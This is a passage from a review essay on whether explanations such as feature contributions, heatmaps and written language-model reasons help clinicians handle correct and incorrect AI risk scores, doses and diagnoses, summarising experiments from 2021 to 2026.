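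The conflicts did little damage to trust as long as the alert was right. Six participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would probably always take an alert seriously, even if the explanation was "not that great". But the content of the explanation still mattered. Twelve participants trusted a tool more when it fitted their own thinking, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred one of the two methods for that reason. Four said a plausible explanation could support or challenge their view. Participants also expected to lose trust in a tool that was repeatedly wrong.

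Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tolerate conflicting explanations if the prediction is accurate and the reasons make clinical sense. But nobody on the ward knows whether an alert is accurate when it appears. The study included no wrong predictions, so it can't show whether a conflict would have made anyone suspicious of a false alarm. Tolerating conflicts is also easier to justify for an alert that prompts a bedside check than for treatment advice. One doctor would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose.

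The paper also claims that explanations matter less as users gain experience with a tool. This is plausible, but it rests on what people said in a single interview about a prototype, not on observing them over time.

### Three readings of an implausible reason

The doctor treating the woman with raised lactate might see a long bar for the number of times nurses have recorded her vital signs. Counts of this kind appeared in all three lists from Queensland. Taking someone's blood pressure doesn't make them ill, so the reason would look absurd.

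The model may be wrong about a patient. For example, she may be in a research study that requires hourly readings, and the model may be treating that routine schedule as a sign of danger. In that case, the doctor should discount the score.

The explanation may be wrong instead. The model may have relied mainly on her oxygen saturation, while the explanation method attributed part of the score to the number of readings because the two are correlated. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can never fully close the gap between the explanation and what the model used. The score could then be sound, and rejecting it because of the bar would be under-reliance.

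The model may also have found a real signal. Nurses check a patient more often when they are worried, so the number of checks may add their judgement to the score. The bar looks the same in all three cases, and the doctor can't decide what to do from its implausibility alone.

Asking the nurse is probably the quickest way to learn more. If the readings follow a research schedule, their count is weak evidence about the woman's condition. If the nurse is worried, the doctor can ask why. But he should avoid counting her concern twice, since the score may already include it.

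A what-if tool could help test the explanation. If replacing 24 readings with the usual 6 lowers the score from 30% to 12%, the model depends on the count. If the score barely moves, the bar may reflect a correlated feature, like bicarbonate in the earlier example. The test can fail when the altered record is unrealistic, such as one describing a very unwell patient whom nurses rarely check.

A second explanation method would help less, because the doctor couldn't tell which to believe if the two gave different reasons, and both might have the same flaw if they agreed.

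A doctor can't tell from one patient whether an unfamiliar pattern is real. The doctor would need to know how often earlier patients with similar scores and similarly frequent readings later deteriorated. If the hospital had enough such patients, it could calculate this rate in advance and show it beside the score.

Examining the woman again or repeating her lactate test would show more directly whether she is in danger, whatever the reason for the bar. But it wouldn't show whether the model is wrong to use the count, and the same bar may appear for another patient. So the doctor also needs a way to report the odd reason to the people who maintain the model, who can check it across many patients.

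## Do feature contributions help a clinician who disagrees with a risk score or treatment advice?

Interviews can show which reasons clinicians find odd or reassuring, but experiments are needed to show whether those reasons change decisions. Seven experiments published between 2021 and 2026 compared giving clinicians advice alone (a probability, a dose or a choice of treatment) with giving them advice plus an explanation, usually a list of feature contributions. Most measured how far clinicians moved towards the advice, and only one included deliberately wrong advice.

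### Do clinicians move further when they see reasons?

The clearest case of an explanation changing people's estimates is still the 2022 experiment by Panigutti and colleagues, in which the median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without. But the advice was only a warning that the patient would have a heart attack, which the researchers counted as 100%. Someone who had estimated 40% had little reason to move towards a warning that gave no number. One doctor wanted the system to give a number, as she had been asked to do. The explanation may have had a large effect partly because people were so little influenced by the warning alone.

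A year later, a longer experiment found no such effect. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) gave 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors in Vienna the paper records of 59 real, critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and estimated again. The doctor also chose between intensive care and palliative care. Each doctor had up to four hours to assess all 59 patients.

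The doctors saw the same predefined probability with or without a chart of the most influential factors, though they believed the two versions came from different AI systems. The median weight of advice, which measures how far doctors moved their estimates toward the computer's, was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.115). In 30% of cases, the doctors did not change their estimate. When they did, they typically moved it about halfway to the computer's.

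Small shifts could still matter to patients. In the researchers' statistical model, a patient whose doctor estimated a 50.6% chance of survival had a 50% chance of admission to intensive care, and each extra percentage point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16. The typical shift towards the advice was 4 points. Starting from 50.6%, an increase of that size would raise the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

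The chart in the Vienna experiment mixed real and invented factors, and the researchers generated all their values at random. It did not give the advice any more influence, but this result is little evidence of how doctors would respond to an accurate chart. The experiment is more informative about stated trust. In February 2023, at least seven months later, the doctors who still remembered the two systems gave the one with the chart a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 and the other a 4.

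*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple feature list with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor saw 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases came without advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, and the rest with an AI system's doses, either alone or with the feature list.

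The AI system's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with the doses that doctors gave the same patients without advice. The shift was 85 ml an hour when doctors also saw the feature list. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the list. This measure ignores direction, so it shows that the advice influenced doses, but not that every doctor moved towards it. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that the list did not significantly increase adherence beyond the advice alone.

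The doctors may hardly have read the list. They took an average of 83 seconds per case with it and 79 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Italian comparison of formats, two clinicians thinking aloud had needed 17 seconds for a SHAP chart. Alternatively, Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go, or that they may have settled on a rule of thumb after many tiring decisions. Some doctors also commented that the listed features made no physiological sense.

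### A later comparison with a clinical interpretation

A 2025 comparison in *npj Digital Medicine* did find an effect. Sixty-three doctors made decisions about blood products for patients before surgery, using three versions of a decision-support system. One version gave only the result, one added a SHAP chart, and one added the chart and a clinical interpretation of it.

| | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical interpretation |
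|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mean trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Mean usability score (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The usability score comes from ten statements about the system that users rate from 1 to 5. The doctors found the version with the most information no more complex than the plain result (1.94 and 1.97 on the statement that the system was unnecessarily complex). This is encouraging because clinicians in interviews often struggled with SHAP charts. The doctors were also more willing to use that version frequently.

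Trust and behaviour did not always rise together. Among the 20 doctors in surgical departments, the trust score rose from 25.1 with the result only to 30.9 with the full explanation, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not significant. Among the 14 emergency doctors, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These groups are too small to show that surgeons are especially resistant to advice, but a hospital that asked its surgeons only about trust could overestimate how much the explanation had changed their decisions.

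It is also unclear whether the doctors valued the interpretation's clinical content or just found words easier than a chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes experiments with medical students and members of the public that compared SHAP with another way of calculating contributions. Participants said they understood and trusted the other method more, but largely because they preferred text. If the same is true of doctors, a plain sentence about lactate might help them as much as a carefully written clinical interpretation.

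### What does moving towards the advice show?

Suppose a doctor first estimates a risk of 20% and the system estimates 60%. The doctor's final estimate is 40% with a weight of advice of 0.50, and about 49% with a weight of 0.73. If 60% of similar patients have the event, the higher weight leaves the doctor off by about 11 points instead of 20. If only 20% of them do, it leaves the doctor off by about 29 points instead of 20.

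Weight of advice measures how far doctors move toward the advice, whether it is right or wrong. The 2025 comparison did not vary whether the advice was right, so its results show that the fuller explanations were more persuasive, but not whether they made the doctors' decisions better or worse.

Varying the correctness of a probability is harder than varying the correctness of a diagnosis. If a doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of survival and the patient dies, the estimate may still have been reasonable, because three in ten such patients die. Researchers need many patients and a score that rewards good probabilities. A common one is the Brier score,

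$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

where *N* is the number of patients, *p* is the estimate for a patient and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A doctor who moves from 70% to 50% for a patient who survives goes from an error of 0.09 to one of 0.25. For a patient who dies, the same move improves the error from 0.49 to 0.25.

An experiment like the one in Vienna could compare doctors' scores before and after the advice, with and without the explanation. The researchers would need to analyze patients for whom the advice was closer to the outcome separately from those for whom the doctor's first estimate was closer. Otherwise, if the model is usually better than the doctors, every persuasive explanation would look useful, as in the hundred invented cases. Survival also depends on the care a patient receives, so the outcome is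 an imperfect test of an estimate that assumed an intensive care bed.

### Antidepressants: right and wrong advice

The experiment that planted wrong advice is the oldest of the seven. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. For each patient, five specialists had rated 24 drugs as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1). Right advice recommended a drug the specialists rated best, and wrong advice one they rated poor. In one case, the wrong advice was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines favour other drugs for such patients.

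The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a real model. They attributed each recommendation to a different model so that participants would not form an opinion about how reliable any one model was. Each clinician judged five cases without advice and twelve with it. The advice was right in eight of the twelve and wrong in four.

The advice came in four forms. The first had no explanation. The second had an empty explanation, which mentioned only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The third listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The fourth gave prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The empty explanation was a control to test whether clinicians responded to the mere presence of an explanation.

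The table gives the clinicians' mean scores. Without any advice, the mean was 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' mean score without advice was 0.357. Right advice did not significantly improve it, whatever explanation came with the advice, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.299. The mean across all twelve cases with advice was 0.356, so the harm from wrong advice is not visible in that average alone.

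Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a feature list, and this was the only combination with a score significantly below the score without advice. The list gave no visible protection against wrong advice, but the data do not establish that it made wrong advice more dangerous, because the difference between 0.262 with the list and 0.298 without an explanation was not significant. Clinicians given wrong advice scored highest when it came with the prescribing rules, but that advantage could also be due to chance.

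The clinicians did not seem to notice that they were doing worse with wrong advice. Their confidence was about 3.6 out of 5 with wrong advice and 3.7 without any. However, they rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 and 3.52 out of 5), so some probably sensed a problem.

Some of the data may be unreliable. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. One in five said they were extremely familiar with machine learning. This group chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, even though participants with greater familiarity tended to rate the advice more highly. They also tended to choose less accurately. Picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so some of the extremely familiar group may not have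 been reading the cases. Careless answers would have made any real difference between the explanations harder to detect.

The study also cannot identify when individual clinicians disagreed with the advice, because they did not record a first choice before seeing each recommendation. The cases without advice were separate items, shown in a random order. Wrong advice lowered average performance, but the averages don't show how many clinicians abandoned a good choice because of it.

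### Faulty reasons for an insulin dose

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, kept the advice the same and altered the reasons given for it. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes once without help, once with a model's recommended dose, and once with both the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference dose for each patient.

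The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the dose, and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. The overall improvement was significant, but the improvement after the explanation was added was not. The explanation always came in the last round, so some of the gain may be because the clinicians had already seen the patients. The four less experienced clinicians became more accurate, while the accuracy of the four more experienced ones hardly changed. Both groups became more confident.

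For ten cases, He and colleagues then replaced the real explanations with faulty ones by randomly shuffling the contributions among the features. Specialists checked that none of the results happened to make sense. The clinicians did not know about the change. With the faulty explanations, the system helped them less and sometimes made them do worse, especially the less experienced clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations and responded to their content, which the Vienna experiment could not show. It is harder to tell whether they responded well, because He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. The score falls when a clinician sees a nonsensical explanation and keeps a good dose but feels less sure of it, which is a sensible reaction. It also falls when a clinician abandons a good dose because the reasons look wrong,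 which is under-reliance.

The test also leaves out the most dangerous combination, a wrong dose with plausible reasons. The way He and colleagues built their explanations could make that combination more common. Three specialists reviewed the explanations in several rounds, and engineers added rules to the explanation method until the reasons fitted medical knowledge. The rules did not change the model that recommended the dose.

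Correcting an explanation with a rule can hide a fault in the model, as one of their examples shows. A patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation presented this combination as a reason for less insulin, which is medically absurd. After the engineers added a rule, the explanation presented it as a reason for more. If the explanation method had made a mistake, the rule corrected it. But if the model really did lower the dose in response to this pattern, the original explanation was accurate and the rule hid the model's fault.

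The share of explanation items that specialists rated fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. "Correct" here means consistent with medical knowledge, so a correct item may not describe what the model did. An implausible reason, such as the bar for the number of vital-sign readings, may be a flaw in the explanation or a warning about the model, so rules that remove every implausible reason also remove these warnings.

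### When nobody knows the right answer

Sepsis treatment raises a more basic problem, because specialists disagree about the best dose of fluid or vasopressor for a particular patient. The 86 doctors in the dosing experiment used advice from the AI Clinician, a well-known model. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this model with newer records and tested it with 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system.

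The model sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and laboratory values. For each group it compares 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and recommends the one with the best estimated outcome. The clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from the records. They saw no recommendation for the first patient. For the second they saw the recommendation in words, for the third they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the last they saw a ranking of alternative treatments.

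The clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than as text alone. The chart did not appear to affect how often they agreed with the recommendation. The higher rating may partly reflect practice, since everyone saw the conditions in the same order.

Sivaraman and colleagues also used SHAP to explain why the patient belonged to a particular group, rather than why the model recommended a treatment. A clinician who disagreed with the treatment could see from the chart that low blood pressure had helped to put her in that group, but not why the model recommended a vasopressor over more fluid for it.

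Sivaraman and colleagues saw four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and some relied on at least part of it in every decision. Others considered it as a whole and then either accepted or overrode it. The rest negotiated, following some parts and rejecting, adjusting or delaying others. For instance, a clinician might give the extra fluid now and wait to see whether the patient still needed a vasopressor. If researchers counted only full agreement, they would record this as a rejection, even though the advice may have changed the treatment.

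The researchers judged the choices against three standards: the model's advice, what the patient's own clinicians had done, and what most of the senior doctors in the study chose without advice.

| Patient | Model's advice | Patient's own clinicians | Most senior doctors in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 76 | Same fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor |
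| Woman, 39 | More of both | More fluid, same vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor |
| Man, 74 | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor |
| Woman, 63 | More fluid, same vasopressor | Same fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor |

The model agreed with the patients' own clinicians on one of the four patients and with the senior doctors on two. A clinician who followed the model for the 63-year-old woman was over-relying on it if judged against her own clinician, but was making the same choice as most of the senior doctors. Over-reliance and under-reliance have no fixed meaning without a right answer, so no experiment of this kind can show whether an explanation reduced either.

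A patient's outcome does not show whether the clinician or the model was right, because someone with sepsis can die despite the best treatment, and nobody can observe what would have happened with a different dose. Developers use records of past patients to estimate how well a model's advice would work, giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted much as the model would have. But those patients may have been more or less ill than others in ways the records don't show. Neither of the 2023 sepsis studies could draw on a completed bedside trial showing that the model's advice saved lives.

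Researchers could instead ask whether advice makes treatment more consistent. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors' doses varied less when the recommended dose was lower than what unaided doctors gave, and more when it was higher. But consistency is a poor measure of correctness, because every doctor on a ward could agree on the wrong dose.

The antidepressant experiment suggests a better approach, because its five specialists could identify some clearly poor drugs without having to agree on the best one. Sepsis specialists could likewise agree that certain doses would harm a particular patient, even if they disagree about the ideal dose. An experiment could then recommend those doses and test whether clinicians reject them more often when they see an explanation. This would show whether explanations help clinicians avoid the worst mistakes, though not whether they help with finer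 judgements.

### What the experiments support

Feature contributions don't consistently affect how far clinicians move towards a model's advice. They increased movement in the 2022 and 2025 studies, but not in the Vienna study or the sepsis dosing experiment, both from 2023. The 2025 comparison is a good reason not to treat the 2023 results as a general rule, especially for explanations that include a clinical interpretation. It doesn't show whether such explanations protect clinicians from bad advice, a question Jacobs and colleagues raised in 2021. Nor does the 2026 insulin study, because it varied the quality of the reasons but not of the dose.

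Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. In the Vienna study, they remembered trusting the system with explanations more than the one without, although it had not influenced them more. In the sepsis dosing experiment, how useful doctors thought the explanation was did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice.

Feature contributions could still help in a disagreement. The lists in the antidepressant and Vienna experiments did not come from a real model's calculations, so they could not have shown why a real model had gone wrong. A fair test would give clinicians a relevant fact that the model lacks, like the doctor who knew that his patient's lactate test followed a seizure. It would record their first estimate, then show some of them the model's actual contributions. It would also include patients for whom the model is right and the extra fact is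 a distraction, because otherwise a list that only made clinicians more sceptical would look like a success.

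## Do heatmaps, example images and written reasons help clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis?

Most of the experiments on scores and doses did not include advice that was clearly wrong. Wrong advice is easier to identify in diagnosis, because a biopsy or a later test often shows what a patient had. Researchers can then show clinicians a mistaken diagnosis, with and without an explanation, and compare how many accept it.

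The best-known experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023), tested heatmaps. In the United States, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways). Some of the predictions they saw came from a standard model, and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

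Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each kind of help.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased model, their accuracy fell about two points less if they saw heatmaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They still did much worse than with no model. A heatmap could in principle expose this kind of bias by colouring parts of the image unrelated to the lungs. But it marks a region without showing what the model found there, and a clinician who already suspects pneumonia can take almost any colour over the chest as support for that diagnosis.

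### Written reasons for right and wrong advice

Written reasons at least name the findings meant to support an answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested them on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 exam-style cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The task was to choose the right drug from five, although the paper calls these decisions diagnostic.

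In one case, a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack needed a lipid-lowering drug. The language model GPT-4o estimated a 70% chance that atorvastatin was the right choice. Students in the explanation groups also read that the man's LDL cholesterol was above target and that statins help patients with heart disease.

Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. A scoring rule paid them for reporting their beliefs honestly.

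GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. When it was right, students who saw reasons with its advice were 6.3 points more accurate than students who saw the advice alone. When it was wrong, they were 4.9 points less accurate. Both differences were statistically significant.

Khanna and colleagues argue that language models write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and that readers take a good argument as a sign of a good answer. The students trusted wrong advice somewhat less than right advice. After wrong advice with reasons, they changed their beliefs as if the model were right 79% of the time, compared with 88% after right advice. Both figures are higher than the model's true accuracy. The students' confidence also rose by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

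Reasons for wrong advice lowered students' accuracy more when the model also showed its uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the model's top two choices with a probability for each. Adding reasons to wrong advice lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students unsure, and the reasons then persuaded them to accept the wrong advice.

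Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had done well in an opening test and were suitably unsure of themselves. They lost 12.4 points when the model was wrong and gained only 3.6. If that gain came when the model was right, as the paper's ratio of benefit to harm implies, the reasons left this group slightly worse off overall. Weaker, overconfident students had a net gain of 9.9 points.

The paper often calls its participants physicians, which is misleading. They averaged 61.7% in the opening test, well below the model. Experienced doctors might respond differently.

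### How the net gain depends on the model

Averaged over all cases, the reasons raised the students' accuracy by about 3.3 points. If *a* is the share of cases in which the model is right, then

$$\text{net gain}=6.3\,a-4.9\,(1-a)$$

The table applies this formula to models of different accuracy, assuming that the effects of right and wrong advice stay the same.

| Model is right in | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net gain in points |
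|---|---|---|---|
| 42% of cases | 2.6 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 62% | 3.9 | 1.9 | +2.0 |
| 73% | 4.6 | 1.3 | +3.3 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 0.5 | +5.2 |

Reasons have no net effect on average accuracy when the model is right in about 44% of cases. When it is right more often than that, they improve average accuracy, even though they make wrong advice more harmful. Yielding more to the model had a similar effect in the hundred invented cases.

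Current models can still fall below that point on hard cases. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) showed images of 200 biopsied skin lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the most capable language models of October 2026. Each chose the right diagnosis from six options for about 42% of the lesions. An image-recognition network that Google described in 2015, and that Lynch had retrained on skin images, was right for 62%. This was one dermatologist's own test, not a peer-reviewed study, and the lesions were harder than usual because a clinician had been worried enough to biopsy every one. Still, a model's general ability is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular kind of image.

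The formula also counts every error equally. A doctor who discharges a patient with melanoma does far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary biopsy, so a net gain in accuracy could still leave patients worse off. The effects may also change over time, because people who use a poor model for long enough may learn to distrust it.

### When clinicians ignore right advice

A trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that rejecting correct advice was a bigger problem than following wrong advice, the danger Khanna and colleagues concentrate on. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial. In 2023, 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans, with no AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations drawn on the scan. The AI's advice was correct for 80% of the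 scans.

In both groups, rejecting right advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did. This may be partly because right advice was four times as common. Suppose a clinician rejects one in five right predictions and accepts half of the wrong ones. On 50 scans, the clinician would make eight errors from under-reliance and five from over-reliance, despite being much more likely to err when the advice is wrong. So the finding doesn't mean that clinicians are good at catching the AI's mistakes.

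Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI (odds ratio 1.84, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who would be right about 70% of the time alone would be right about 81% of the time with it. Yesil credits the annotations with making clinicians less hesitant to accept correct advice, but the odds ratio can't show this because it combines the effect of the annotations with that of the advice itself. Yesil's only comparison with predictions without annotations is that clinicians rated the annotated version slightly more useful.

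When the annotated advice was right, clinicians read scans 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Checking the marked areas may have taken up the time the AI saved.

### Dermatologists who did better with explanations

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit. In the study, 76 dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified images, half of which showed melanomas. They first saw each image with only a model's diagnosis. Later they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named a visual characteristic that dermatologists use and marked where it appeared.

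The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates for melanomas and for moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. The average gain amounts to less than half an extra image diagnosed correctly per person. More experienced dermatologists did not gain more or less than others.

An earlier experiment by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust. Their diagnostic accuracy also rose, but not significantly. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the 2025 result may have been better because the new model was more accurate and showed only the explanation with the highest certainty, and because the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust while making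 each diagnosis.

Repetition could also explain the result, because the explanations always came in the second round, when the dermatologists were looking at each image again. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered the images, but they could still have become better at the task or more used to the tool.

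The team also tracked where the dermatologists looked. Without explanations, their gaze paused on 19.6 points when they disagreed with the model and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, it paused on 22.7 and 16.7. Disagreement seemed to make them look harder. Explanations did not reduce this effort, but may have directed some of it to the reasons.

It is much less clear whether that effort helped dermatologists catch the model's mistakes. In the eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the model in 109 of 753 cases without explanations and 95 with them, so some of the gain in accuracy probably came from following the model more often. Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rounds for wrong predictions, but they report this among the results on eye movements. The paper doesn't separately report how often dermatologists rejected wrong diagnoses.

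### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) do report that rate in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 cases from a series of image quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

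A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no justification, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument ending in one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five gave no significant improvement over working alone.

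Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors find and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's answer, or its top answer when it gave a list.

| | Bare answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with correct reasons | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
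| Followed a right diagnosis with faulty reasons | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with correct reasons | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with faulty reasons | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

(The "bare" answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, which is why they appear in the rows about reasons.)

The step-by-step reasons were much safer than the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list feels complete, so doctors stop thinking of other options. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with a bare answer, so the reasons didn't make the errors easier to catch.

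They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasons were faulty than when the reasons were sound. If they had been checking each step, faulty reasons should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. The number of cases is small, but this pattern makes it less likely that close checking produced the gain.

Another explanation is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its answers. It got one more case right out of 20 than when it gave a bare answer, which alone could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for whether the diagnosis and reasons were correct, and radiologists were still more accurate with step-by-step reasons than with the bare answer (p = 0.016). But when they kept only cases in which GPT-4 did equally well or badly in every format, accuracy was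 94.0% with the reasons and 89.6% with the bare answer, and the format had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, as they point out, so it may miss a real benefit.

The radiologists didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the rates at which they matched GPT-4's answers don't show how often it changed their minds. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

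### Four kinds of explanation for skin conditions

The widest comparison of formats is Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which became a *Nature Medicine* article in August 2026. It tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in separate experiments. Every participant saw one of four displays:

- the model's prediction and its confidence
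- the prediction with a heatmap
- the prediction with similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction with written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

The members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The model was right about ten and wrong about two. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each display in percentage points.

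| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written reasons looked best across all the images only because five out of six predictions were right. Based on these figures, written reasons would be worse than showing the prediction alone if the model were right in less than about 58% of cases.

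The public also found it hard to judge the written reasons. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of each explanation, and when the model was right, the public trusted poorly rated written reasons more than poorly rated heatmaps or similar images. In one case, the model misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetric too, which most people without medical training wouldn't know.

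### How well did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of skin diseases and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Most photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease, that doctors diagnose less reliably on dark skin. The rest showed one of 30 other common conditions. The researchers expected the model to be right about 79% of the time.

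Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The prediction alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis most, by 25.8 points, and written reasons raised it least, by 17.7 points, but this difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.268).

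Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that medical training protects doctors from bad advice, but physicians who are right about one case in nine have few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another because the AI suggested it has also followed bad advice, with no effect on accuracy. The result shows that wrong advice did little further damage in this task, but not that physicians resisted it.

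The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students to see whether experience mattered. They called participants deferential if they were right on at least some cases where the AI was right and on none where it was wrong. A slightly but significantly larger share of students than physicians met this definition (p = 0.037). But the label depends on skill as well as deference. A participant who ignored the AI would still count as deferential if they missed the two or three cases the AI got wrong.

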